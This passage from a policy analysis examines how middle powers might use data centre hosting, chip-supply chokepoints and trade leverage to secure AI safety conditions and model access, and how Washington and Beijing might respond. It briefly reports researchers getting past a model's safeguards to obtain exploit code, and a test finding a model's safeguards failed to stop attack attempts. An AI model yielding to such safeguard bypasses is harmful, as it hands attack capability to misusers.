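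The UAE has the largest project. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the work. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion.

The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE would also prevent chips from being diverted, and the two governments would tighten checks on who uses the computers. The computing capacity is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to "robust US security standards" and a joint working group to monitor progress.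 In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador described regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments.

The UAE agreement therefore has many of the mechanisms that a safety condition would need, but its purpose is to keep American technology from leaking. The published terms do not cover how OpenAI trains or tests its models, and the main obligations fall on the host. There may be room to add more terms, since *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that the Gulf deals still need formal governance and oversight.

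The UAE also has money to bargain with. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a role in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But the Iran war has made the country a riskier place to build, and having to reassure investors about missiles leaves it badly placed to ask them for safety conditions as well. Officials are considering spreading the campus across several sites, adding air defences and putting some of it underground.

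In Norway, OpenAI did not sign its own lease for a planned data centre but still expects to use the site. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik, with priority access to computing capacity for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, and no safety condition. OpenAI had wanted about half the site but never concluded a deal with the developer, Nscale, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 more chips there. OpenAI will now lease the capacity through Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. A safety condition in OpenAI's own lease would have been lost when the deal fell through, so a host should apply safety terms to every developer whose models run on the site.

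Britain came closest to putting hosting and safety in one document. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), covers possible data centre projects and a possible programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. But it is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not make the data centres conditional on sharing that information. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain also lists both data centre exports and cooperation between the two governments' AI institutes, but makes neither a condition of the other.

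Several of the British data centre plans then fell through. OpenAI dropped Stargate UK (The Decoder, *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*). It had apparently never visited one of the main sites before announcing the project (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026). In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a planned site at Loughton, near London (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). The site was meant to hold 23,040 Nvidia processors, but its power connection could slip into the 2030s (Radar Digital, *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse*, 2026). Britain had little to withhold from companies it could not supply with electricity. Its institute kept testing models, so cooperation on testing did not depend on the data centres.

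Asian deals follow the same pattern. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK, South Korea's main memory producers, and agreed with the science ministry to explore data centres outside Seoul. Google announced a $15 billion data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India, the same month. Both announcements were about capacity and investment and included no conditions on how the companies develop their models.

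### Trading capacity for access

Some analysts want host states to ask for guaranteed access to models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht calls this "compute for access". A government would help a lab get data centres built, and in return the lab would sign a long-term agreement covering what it provides to the state and the terms on which it sells to local companies.

Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers: a lab may raise its prices, divert scarce computing capacity to other uses, or cut a country off. Being able to switch between models protects against higher prices, and buying from data centres in several countries makes diversion less harmful. A cut-off is harder to prepare for. Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive government work, and a less advanced developer in an allied country as a fallback.

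Leicht's *Cut Off* adds an enforcement mechanism. The host would offer subsidised electricity in return for a contractual guarantee of access. If the lab or its cloud partner broke the contract, the host could switch off the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it could not run.

In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht estimated that a country able to offer a gigawatt within one or two years could probably obtain "access parity", meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also go on sale there. Leicht would rather negotiate with labs than with Washington, because the US government can link a technology agreement to any other dispute. The American–British technology deal ran into trouble in December 2025, when the United States brought food safety standards into the talks. A lab with data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby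 against restrictions on its foreign customers.

Shamir and Negele (2025) make a similar case for the EU in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, arguing that it should seek "strategic indispensability" instead of trying to build everything itself. Chatham House advises countries to trade specialised capabilities for long-term access, and to use assets such as energy when they first align with a superpower.

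No hosting deal had included a guarantee of access by the time of Leicht's interview. A parity clause would also not have helped in June 2026, because a lab meets such a clause if it denies access to everyone equally, and Anthropic had withdrawn the affected model from American customers as well.

### Whether safety terms could be added

The cost of delay gives a rough idea of how much a host country could ask for. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million. At that rate, the same delay would cost a gigawatt site about $5 billion. A country able to connect the larger site a year before anyone else could in principle demand concessions worth up to that amount. Sending test results and incident reports to a government would cost a lab a tiny fraction of that.

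In practice, the host's conditions can cost the lab no more than the site's advantage over the next-best one is worth. If Sweden can connect the project as quickly as Norway, the lab has no reason to accept an expensive condition from either. Delay would also reduce the advantage. If each year of delay costs the company $5 billion, a safety review that held up construction for six months would cost it about $2.5 billion, far more than the reports themselves. The government should therefore carry out the review during construction and require approval only before the site starts operating.

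Shamir and Negele propose rewarding compliance with faster approval. In the zones they suggest, one authority would approve large data centres within a fixed period, such as 120 days, if they met technical and environmental standards. They also recommend strict security for strategic sites, which could improve Europe's access to advanced American chips.

Security against theft is the easiest safety condition to add, because the lab wants to protect its models and the US government wants to keep them from rivals. The UAE has already accepted audits for a similar purpose, so a host could ask the same inspectors to also check how the lab protects its models.

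A host could also seek parity in information, not just models, by asking for the same test results and incident notices that a lab gives the US government. The lab would already have the documents, although it might need Washington's permission to share classified findings. With such a clause, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach earlier, but only if OpenAI had told American officials first.

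It is harder for a host state to get a lab to change its model. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that middle powers use their leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. That would affect the lab's product worldwide and its relations with its own government. The host would also have to check that the lab had not trained a different model for other users. Hosting a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity would not give a state enough leverage to secure such a change.

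A lab could easily avoid limits on training by doing the restricted work in the United States and using the foreign site only to answer users' requests. The host country could still require notice before a large training run in its territory. It can measure how much electricity the site uses, but it would need the operator's records to know what the computers were doing.

A host that asks for any safety term also has less to offer in exchange for access, and it could lose the ally in Washington that Leicht's plan relies on.

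### Who controls each stage of chip supply

A state that hosts data centres can attach safety conditions to a specific one. States that supply chips or chip-making equipment have fewer competitors but less direct influence over any one lab.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Rough time to replace them | American hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML in the Netherlands, 100%, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | A decade or more | ASML's light source comes from its San Diego subsidiary |
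| Light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them | Japanese firms, about 90% of each | One to several years | Weaker, mainly through American technology in the machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, about 80% in late 2025, with Micron in the United States supplying the rest | Two to three years | American manufacturing tools and design software |
| Fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC in Taiwan, almost every leading AI chip and about 90% of packaging | Three to five years | American tools and software, and Taiwan's need for American arms |

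The replacement times are estimates, since nobody has had to replace a whole stage. They also assume that the new supplier could get equipment from the other stages, which might not be possible in a dispute.

The United States can restrict many of these sales through its foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for certain foreign goods made with American technology or software. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) cites the rule when discussing American limits on China's access to chip-design software. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but after American pressure it did not renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened controls on other chip-making equipment, again after American pressure. Both governments therefore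 know how to run export controls, but they have used them alongside the United States.

The American rule can block a Dutch company's exports but cannot compel them. If the Netherlands refused to license machines for TSMC, the United States could not order ASML to ship them, but it could withhold the American parts that ASML needs to build any machine.

The Dutch government would have a legal basis to try to attach safety conditions to exports of chip-making equipment. EU law allows a member state to control the export of unlisted technology for reasons of public security or human rights, and a government could argue that an unsafe AI model threatens public security. Germany would find it harder to use Zeiss's mirrors as leverage because most such goods move freely within the EU.

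It is hard to apply gentle pressure with any of these products. Akimitsu points out that each is a small part of the finished product's cost, so a higher price barely affects buyers. Their main risk is losing supply altogether. A 20% Dutch tax on lithography machines would raise TSMC's costs but barely change what a lab pays for computing. To influence the lab, the government would have to withhold the machines.

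### Why stopping equipment works slowly

A lithography machine affects a lab only after a chipmaker has installed it and made chips with it, and a cloud company has put those chips in a data centre. That can take well over a year. ASML has delivered roughly 300 EUV machines, which would keep working during a ban on new sales.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. It expects to add 10 units a month this year and 15 a month next year, when its chip suppliers will have new lithography machines. If all chip deliveries stop today, it will have 100 units in two years instead of 400. If only deliveries of the new machines stop, it will still receive 10 units a month and have 340. It loses nothing in the first year and ends the second with 15% less than planned.

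A ban would hurt the supplier much sooner. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 for about €8.3 billion, and a ban would cut into that revenue within months. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls Dutch controls on ASML's machines "an appealing desperation move" for a country left behind by AI, but concedes that they might harm Dutch and European economic interests.

Stopping maintenance would act faster and could reduce chip output within months, because the machines need spare parts and regular work by ASML's engineers. But the same factories make processors for phones, laptops and cars, so lower output would harm many businesses besides AI labs, including European manufacturers.

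Withholding chemicals, memory or finished chips would also take effect faster than withholding new chip-making machines. Factories use up chemicals continually, and some of the light-sensitive ones keep for only a few months. A stoppage at TSMC would affect cloud companies even sooner. But chips already in data centres would keep running, so even this would stop a lab's growth without shutting down its existing models.

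### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of three materials used in chips and displays. The most important were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans chips, and a light-sensitive chemical for EUV lithography. Japan said it was concerned about South Korean export controls. South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had used as forced labour during the Second World War.

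Korean chip production never stopped. Japan granted some licences within weeks, and Korean companies found other suppliers and expanded their own production. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to under 10% in 2022, so Japanese producers lost much of a valuable market.

Liu describes the result as South Korea decoupling from Japan, which is true of hydrogen fluoride but less so of the light-sensitive chemicals. Japan still supplied over three-quarters of South Korea's imports of those chemicals in 2022, down from more than 90%. A simple chemical is easier to replace than one that a factory has to test repeatedly with its own process.

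Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, shortly after South Korea proposed paying the victims through a Korean foundation. The proposal was close to what Japan wanted, but it came almost four years after the controls began, under a new South Korean president who had promised to improve relations. The controls may have contributed, but the change of president probably mattered more.

### The Netherlands and Nexperia

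In September 2025 the Dutch government used a law from 1952 to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court also suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70% of the company's European-made chips. The chips were simple and often cost a few cents, but car factories depended on them, and Honda cut production in North America within weeks. China began allowing exports again in November after a truce with the United States. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

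The Dutch had legal control over Nexperia's head office, but China controlled a stage of production that European customers needed every day. Nexperia's chips were far less advanced than those made with ASML's machines, yet losing them hurt carmakers within a month. ASML's position is stronger because its machines have no substitute, but it also depends on foreign parts and sells to factories that supply Europe.

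### China's rare earth controls

China gained more from its chokepoint than Japan or the Netherlands did from theirs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago factory for a week.

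The United States agreed in June to drop some recent export restrictions, including those on chip-design software, in return for faster licensing. China announced much wider controls in October, then at the end of that month suspended them for a year. In return, the United States lowered tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies.

China obtained these concessions because its controls did damage quickly, buyers had few stocks or alternatives, and its economy is large enough to withstand American retaliation. Its demands were also easy to meet and check, since Washington could reverse a recent tariff or export rule with a signature and Beijing could see at once whether it had. By contrast, a demand that a lab test its models more carefully requires continuing work by the company and repeated checks by outsiders.

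Even this success encouraged customers to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to invest in MP Materials, the main American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Governments weaken a chokepoint by using it, though buyers may need years to replace the supply.

### Which levers suit a limited demand

Hosting data centres is best suited to limited demands. A government can require security audits, incident notices or access for testers at one site, and enforce this by withholding an operating permit without disrupting anything else in the country. The worst likely outcome is losing the investment. Complying has to cost the company less than it gains by choosing that site over rival ones, so the conditions will probably cover the first two levels of demand, disclosure and outside testing, along with better protection against theft.

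South Korea might be able to make a similar demand of companies that buy its memory chips. Google designs its own AI chips, and OpenAI has signed letters of intent directly with Samsung and SK. The South Korean government could ask such buyers to state, when applying for an export licence, that the lab using the chips publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents. This would be harder with Nvidia, which sells its processors to many customers, so the memory built into them could end up with any lab.

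A lab that already does these things would probably sign the statement rather than risk a delay, because Micron could not quickly replace four-fifths of the market. But the threat is credible only if the condition is easy for labs to meet. If South Korea set a condition that was hard to meet and labs refused, its companies would have to give up sales of one of the country's most valuable exports, and Micron would gain customers that might never return.

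Control over lithography, chip-making chemicals and Taiwanese fabrication is useful only for enforcing drastic demands. The Netherlands would not plausibly give up billions of euros in sales because a lab filed an incident report late. A ban on new machines also could not help in an emergency, such as when a lab is about to release a dangerous model, because it would take more than a year to have any effect. It could slow the growth of computing power over several years, so it is better suited to enforcing lasting limits on training than demands about a single model.

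Taiwan and Japan could act faster, but both rely on the United States for their defence. They would risk that defence to change the conduct of an American company, so they would have to consider the AI risk at least as serious as the military one. Controlling a chokepoint also gives a country some protection against losing access to models, as Winter-Levy argues. A government that withheld supplies over safety would give American companies a reason to find other suppliers, and could eventually lose its protection against being cut off from models as well.

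## How could the United States respond to safety conditions set abroad?

Every frontier lab outside China is subject to American law, so a government that sets a safety condition for one of them must consider the US government's reaction as well as the company's. American officials have threatened tariffs and refused visas over foreign technology rules. In June 2026 they also showed that they could stop a lab from serving foreigners at all.

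### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

Foreign access to Anthropic's models was growing in early June. Members of its Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to find weaknesses in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June to join the original 50 or so. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, listed Australia, Canada and France among the countries.

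On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, for selected Glasswing partners, had fewer. US officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

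Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

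Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

Anthropic replied that the danger was small. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including weaker ones already on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have made officials quicker to act, but it does not explain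 why they also asked OpenAI to limit a release two weeks later.

### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also allow it to require a particular company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

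The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Since 2009, it had also said in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, because the customer never receives the code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) also raised questions about it. The department withdrew the order before any court had ruled.

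Foreign governments can take little comfort from these legal doubts. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal penalties, so Anthropic complied the same evening and argued afterwards.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list contained more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), while allied governments still did not know when they would regain access. G7 leaders had suggested to Lutnick a scheme that would have included allied countries or their companies, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Lutnick could change his list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

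OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 models the same day, at the government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each partner by name. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from users and "global partners". OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after further government testing.

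A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing of AI models before release. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, so it had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

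Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious ways around those safeguards, and supply computing power for official tests. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for restoring them and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

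### What the cut-off proved

The June order shows that Washington can cut off an ally within hours, even if the ally has done nothing to provoke it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) likewise argues that alliances did not protect anyone's access. But the order was a security measure, not a reply to foreign regulation, so it is not evidence that Washington would cut off a country for passing an AI safety law.

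The EU lost access to the models while it was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supply chains (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Australia's financial regulator, APRA, told banks and insurers to treat frontier AI as a "sovereign access risk" because a decision made overseas could disrupt a critical service.

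The order also hurt American customers, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. An order against a single country would hurt fewer of them. It would also be easier to carry out, because labs already release products in some countries and not others, whereas Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Such an order might therefore last longer than 18 days.

If a country had already excluded a model for failing its safety condition, the United States would do little damage by cutting off access to that model. It would have to withhold something else, such as other labs' models, cloud services or chips. Trump made a similar threat in August 2025, when he said countries with digital taxes or regulations could face tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports.

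An export order could also prevent a lab from meeting a foreign safety condition. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's foreign staff use the model. If Australia required testing by its own institute and the United States refused a licence, a lab could not obey both governments. It would almost certainly obey the United States, which could prosecute its executives, and leave the Australian market.

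Washington also obtained a change to Fable's safeguards, the third of the four levels of demand, in less than three weeks. The EU has not publicly obtained anything comparable from a frontier lab under its AI Act. The two differ mainly because the US government could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners anywhere, while the EU could only close its own market. But the new filter prevented little harm if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems.

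### Retaliation against technology rules

The best evidence of how Washington might respond to a foreign AI law comes from disputes over taxes, online platforms and privacy.

| Foreign rule | American response | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes in France and other countries, from 2019 | Trade investigations, and tariffs that Washington suspended | Most of the taxes stayed |
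| Canada's digital services tax, 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks | Canada withdrew it two days later |
| British order for access to Apple users' encrypted backups, 2025 | Objections from Trump and his intelligence chief | Britain reportedly limited it to British users |
| EU Code of Practice for AI models, 2025 | A letter from the US mission objecting to the draft | The Commission published the Code |
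| EU laws on online content and digital competition | Tariff threats, visa bans and a trade investigation | The EU kept the laws and continued to fine companies |
| Australian content quotas for streaming services, 2025 | Complaints from trade officials and film studios | Parliament passed them |

Canada gave way fastest. Its tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered several years, and American businesses expected it to cost them about $2 billion. Trump ended trade talks on 27 June, and Canada announced two days later that it would drop the tax. The talks restarted, but Canada gained little else. A month later, Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October he ended the talks again over a television advertisement.

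Britain partly gave up a demand on Apple that the United States opposed. It had secretly ordered the company to provide a way into encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Instead, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British customers. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but newspapers reported that autumn that it had issued a new order covering only people in Britain. The US government had objected most strongly to the effect on Americans. A rule requiring a lab to retrain its model for everyone would also affect Americans, but a rule requiring a report to a local regulator would not.

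The EU has resisted US pressure the longest. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under its law on online content. Later that month, the United States barred five Europeans from entry, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who helped create the law, and campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The US trade office also threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Restricting Mistral would hurt a company that Europe might rely on if it lost access to American models.

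US threats against the EU continued in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, members of Congress wrote a letter asking for an investigation into the EU's platform laws (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). After the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition law that month, Trump announced an investigation and said he was considering a tariff (Ingham 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

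Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US trade representative to impose tariffs or restrict services after finding that a foreign practice is unfair and harms American commerce. It became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. An investigation usually takes months, which gives the other government time to negotiate. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours retaliation, reports that the US and EU had begun talks on the competition law by April. In July, ITIF complained that the EU had continued to fine American companies despite the warnings.

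These cases probably understate the effect of American pressure, because a government may delay or abandon a rule before anyone retaliates. In December 2024, Australia announced a charge on platforms that refuse to pay for news, but it had not introduced a bill a year later. South Korea promised in its trade deal with the United States not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy, according to ITIF (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported in April that the US trade representative still wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU.

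### What would make retaliation more likely

A modest change in the expected loss from retaliation can decide whether a threat is credible. In the earlier example, a government with a good second supplier gained only 2 overall by enforcing its condition, after losing 10 to retaliation. If it expected to lose 13 instead, or expected a one-in-three chance of losing 39, it would no longer enforce the condition.

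A safety condition should provoke less retaliation than a tax if it costs American companies less. A lab's European compliance staff would cost an estimated $100 million a year, a small fraction of Canada's first tax bill, and the money wouldn't go to a foreign treasury. Labs that signed the EU's Code also have little reason to ask Washington to attack it. But a single unhappy company or its investors may be enough to start a dispute. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists a petition about South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an American-listed retailer. Coupang's investors had complained about the Korean government's response to a leak of data from nearly 34 million accounts. A country that punished an AI lab after a security breach could face a similar complaint.

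American officials object most to rules that seem to single out American companies. A safety law for frontier models will almost inevitably seem to do this, because nearly all the companies it covers are American. The complaint would be harder to justify if the law were based on a model's capabilities or training compute and also applied to Chinese labs.

Dependence on the American military gives Washington another form of pressure. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the unequal trade deal of July 2025 partly by citing security and Ukraine. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) warns that armed forces using American AI could face a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows the service or provides a weaker model and denies doing so. Gupta gives no case of this happening with an AI model, but she describes how the American satellite company Planet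 Labs withheld images of Iran at the White House's request, without a formal order.

Trade dependence may matter more than military dependence. Canada sent about three-quarters of its exports to the United States in 2024 and withdrew its tax within two days. Australia relies on the United States for its defence, including a plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines, but sends only about 5% of its goods exports there. It passed the streaming quotas and banned under-16s from major social media platforms. Two cases are too few to establish this, and Canada's tax was much more expensive for American companies than Australia's quotas.

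Washington has many ways to pressure other governments without mentioning AI. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that harmed American commerce. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The findings did not concern technology rules, but these governments control much of the chip supply chain, and a country negotiating a lower tariff has an obvious reason not to annoy Washington by restricting exports over AI safety.

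### Washington is divided over safety rules

American retaliation would be harder to justify if the United States had similar rules of its own. The administration has been inconsistent about such rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models and ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's models. Anthropic objected to that decision but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

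In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September, but they may not support all of the November plan.

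David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. The objection has some merit, because large labs can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller competitors out. It applies less well to the proposed limits on training, which would slow the leading labs.

If Congress adopted a plan like Amodei's, labs would already have most of the documents and test results that foreign governments want, and Washington could hardly call similar requirements unfair. Limits on training would also give people abroad some protection that their own governments can't obtain through market access. But the United States might then expect other countries to accept its tests instead of running their own, and it could refuse to share classified results.

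If Sacks's view prevails, American supporters of regulation could cite a foreign safety law as proof that labs can comply, while opponents could portray it as foreigners making rules for American companies. A middle power would then risk retaliation for a rule that many people in the American industry support.

### How Beijing responds

Few governments have set safety conditions for Chinese labs, so there is little evidence of how Beijing would react. When Italy, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry criticised governments for turning trade and technology into political issues. There is no public record of China retaliating with tariffs or export controls. DeepSeek changed its practices in South Korea.

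China has reacted more strongly when governments excluded a major company. After Sweden barred Huawei from its 5G network in 2020, the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a large Chinese 5G contract fell from about 11% to 2%. A ban on one chatbot would hurt China much less than exclusion from a national 5G network, but a rule that shut out all the leading Chinese labs might provoke a similar response.

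Governments can at least test many Chinese models without Beijing's help. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights later that month. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of the model's hacking ability, published a week after the launch, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But once a model like this can be downloaded, neither a foreign regulator nor Beijing can make everyone who runs it add better safeguards.

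## Can middle powers insure themselves against losing frontier AI, as importers did with energy?

Stocks gave oil importers time to respond to supply cuts, and some gas importers got better terms by building a way to switch suppliers. Access to frontier AI differs from access to either fuel, so middle powers can get some of this insurance very cheaply but can't get the rest.

| | Oil | Pipeline gas | Frontier AI |
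|---|---|---|---|
| Can one supply replace another? | Mostly, though refineries suit particular grades | Yes, given a connecting pipe or terminal | For many tasks, after retesting |
| Can a buyer store it? | Yes, for months | Yes, for a winter | Only open-weight models |
| How does a stock lose value? | Use empties it | Use empties it | Newer models overtake it |
| How long does switching take? | Weeks | Months or years without a terminal | Hours with prepared software, perhaps months without |
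| How many sellers are there? | Dozens of countries | Often one | Several labs in two countries |
| Who can order a cut-off? | Each exporter, for its own oil | The exporter or a transit country | Washington or Beijing |

The 1973 oil embargo failed to keep oil from the United States and the Netherlands because companies could swap cargoes, and Ukraine later bought Russian gas from its western neighbours. Neither method works well for a closed AI model. The lab or its cloud partner serves each customer directly, so a friendly country could share its access only by reselling a service that the lab could cut off for both countries.

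### How a stored model loses value

Leicht likens AI suppliers that restrict deliveries to OPEC, and those that stop them to Russia, but says that nobody can stockpile AI capability. He is right about closed models, because a subscriber has nothing left when the service stops, but a country can store a copy of an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a ministry could keep using its copy for years without depleting it.

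A stored copy of an open-weight model still falls further behind the frontier over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed. A government that stored it in November and got nothing newer would be about 14 months behind a year later.

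How much it matters to be left with an old model depends on the work. A tax office can still use one to summarise letters as well as before, but a bank defending its network has a bigger problem if attackers have newer models. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much defensive work, such as reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the best model. They warn, however, that a lasting gap would add to the advantages attackers already have.

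An oil reserve can fully replace lost imports until it runs out. A stored model never runs out, but it only partly replaces access to frontier AI, and it replaces less of that access over time. A supplier therefore can't count on a date by which the buyer must give in, though it knows the buyer will be slightly worse off each month.

### A second American supplier

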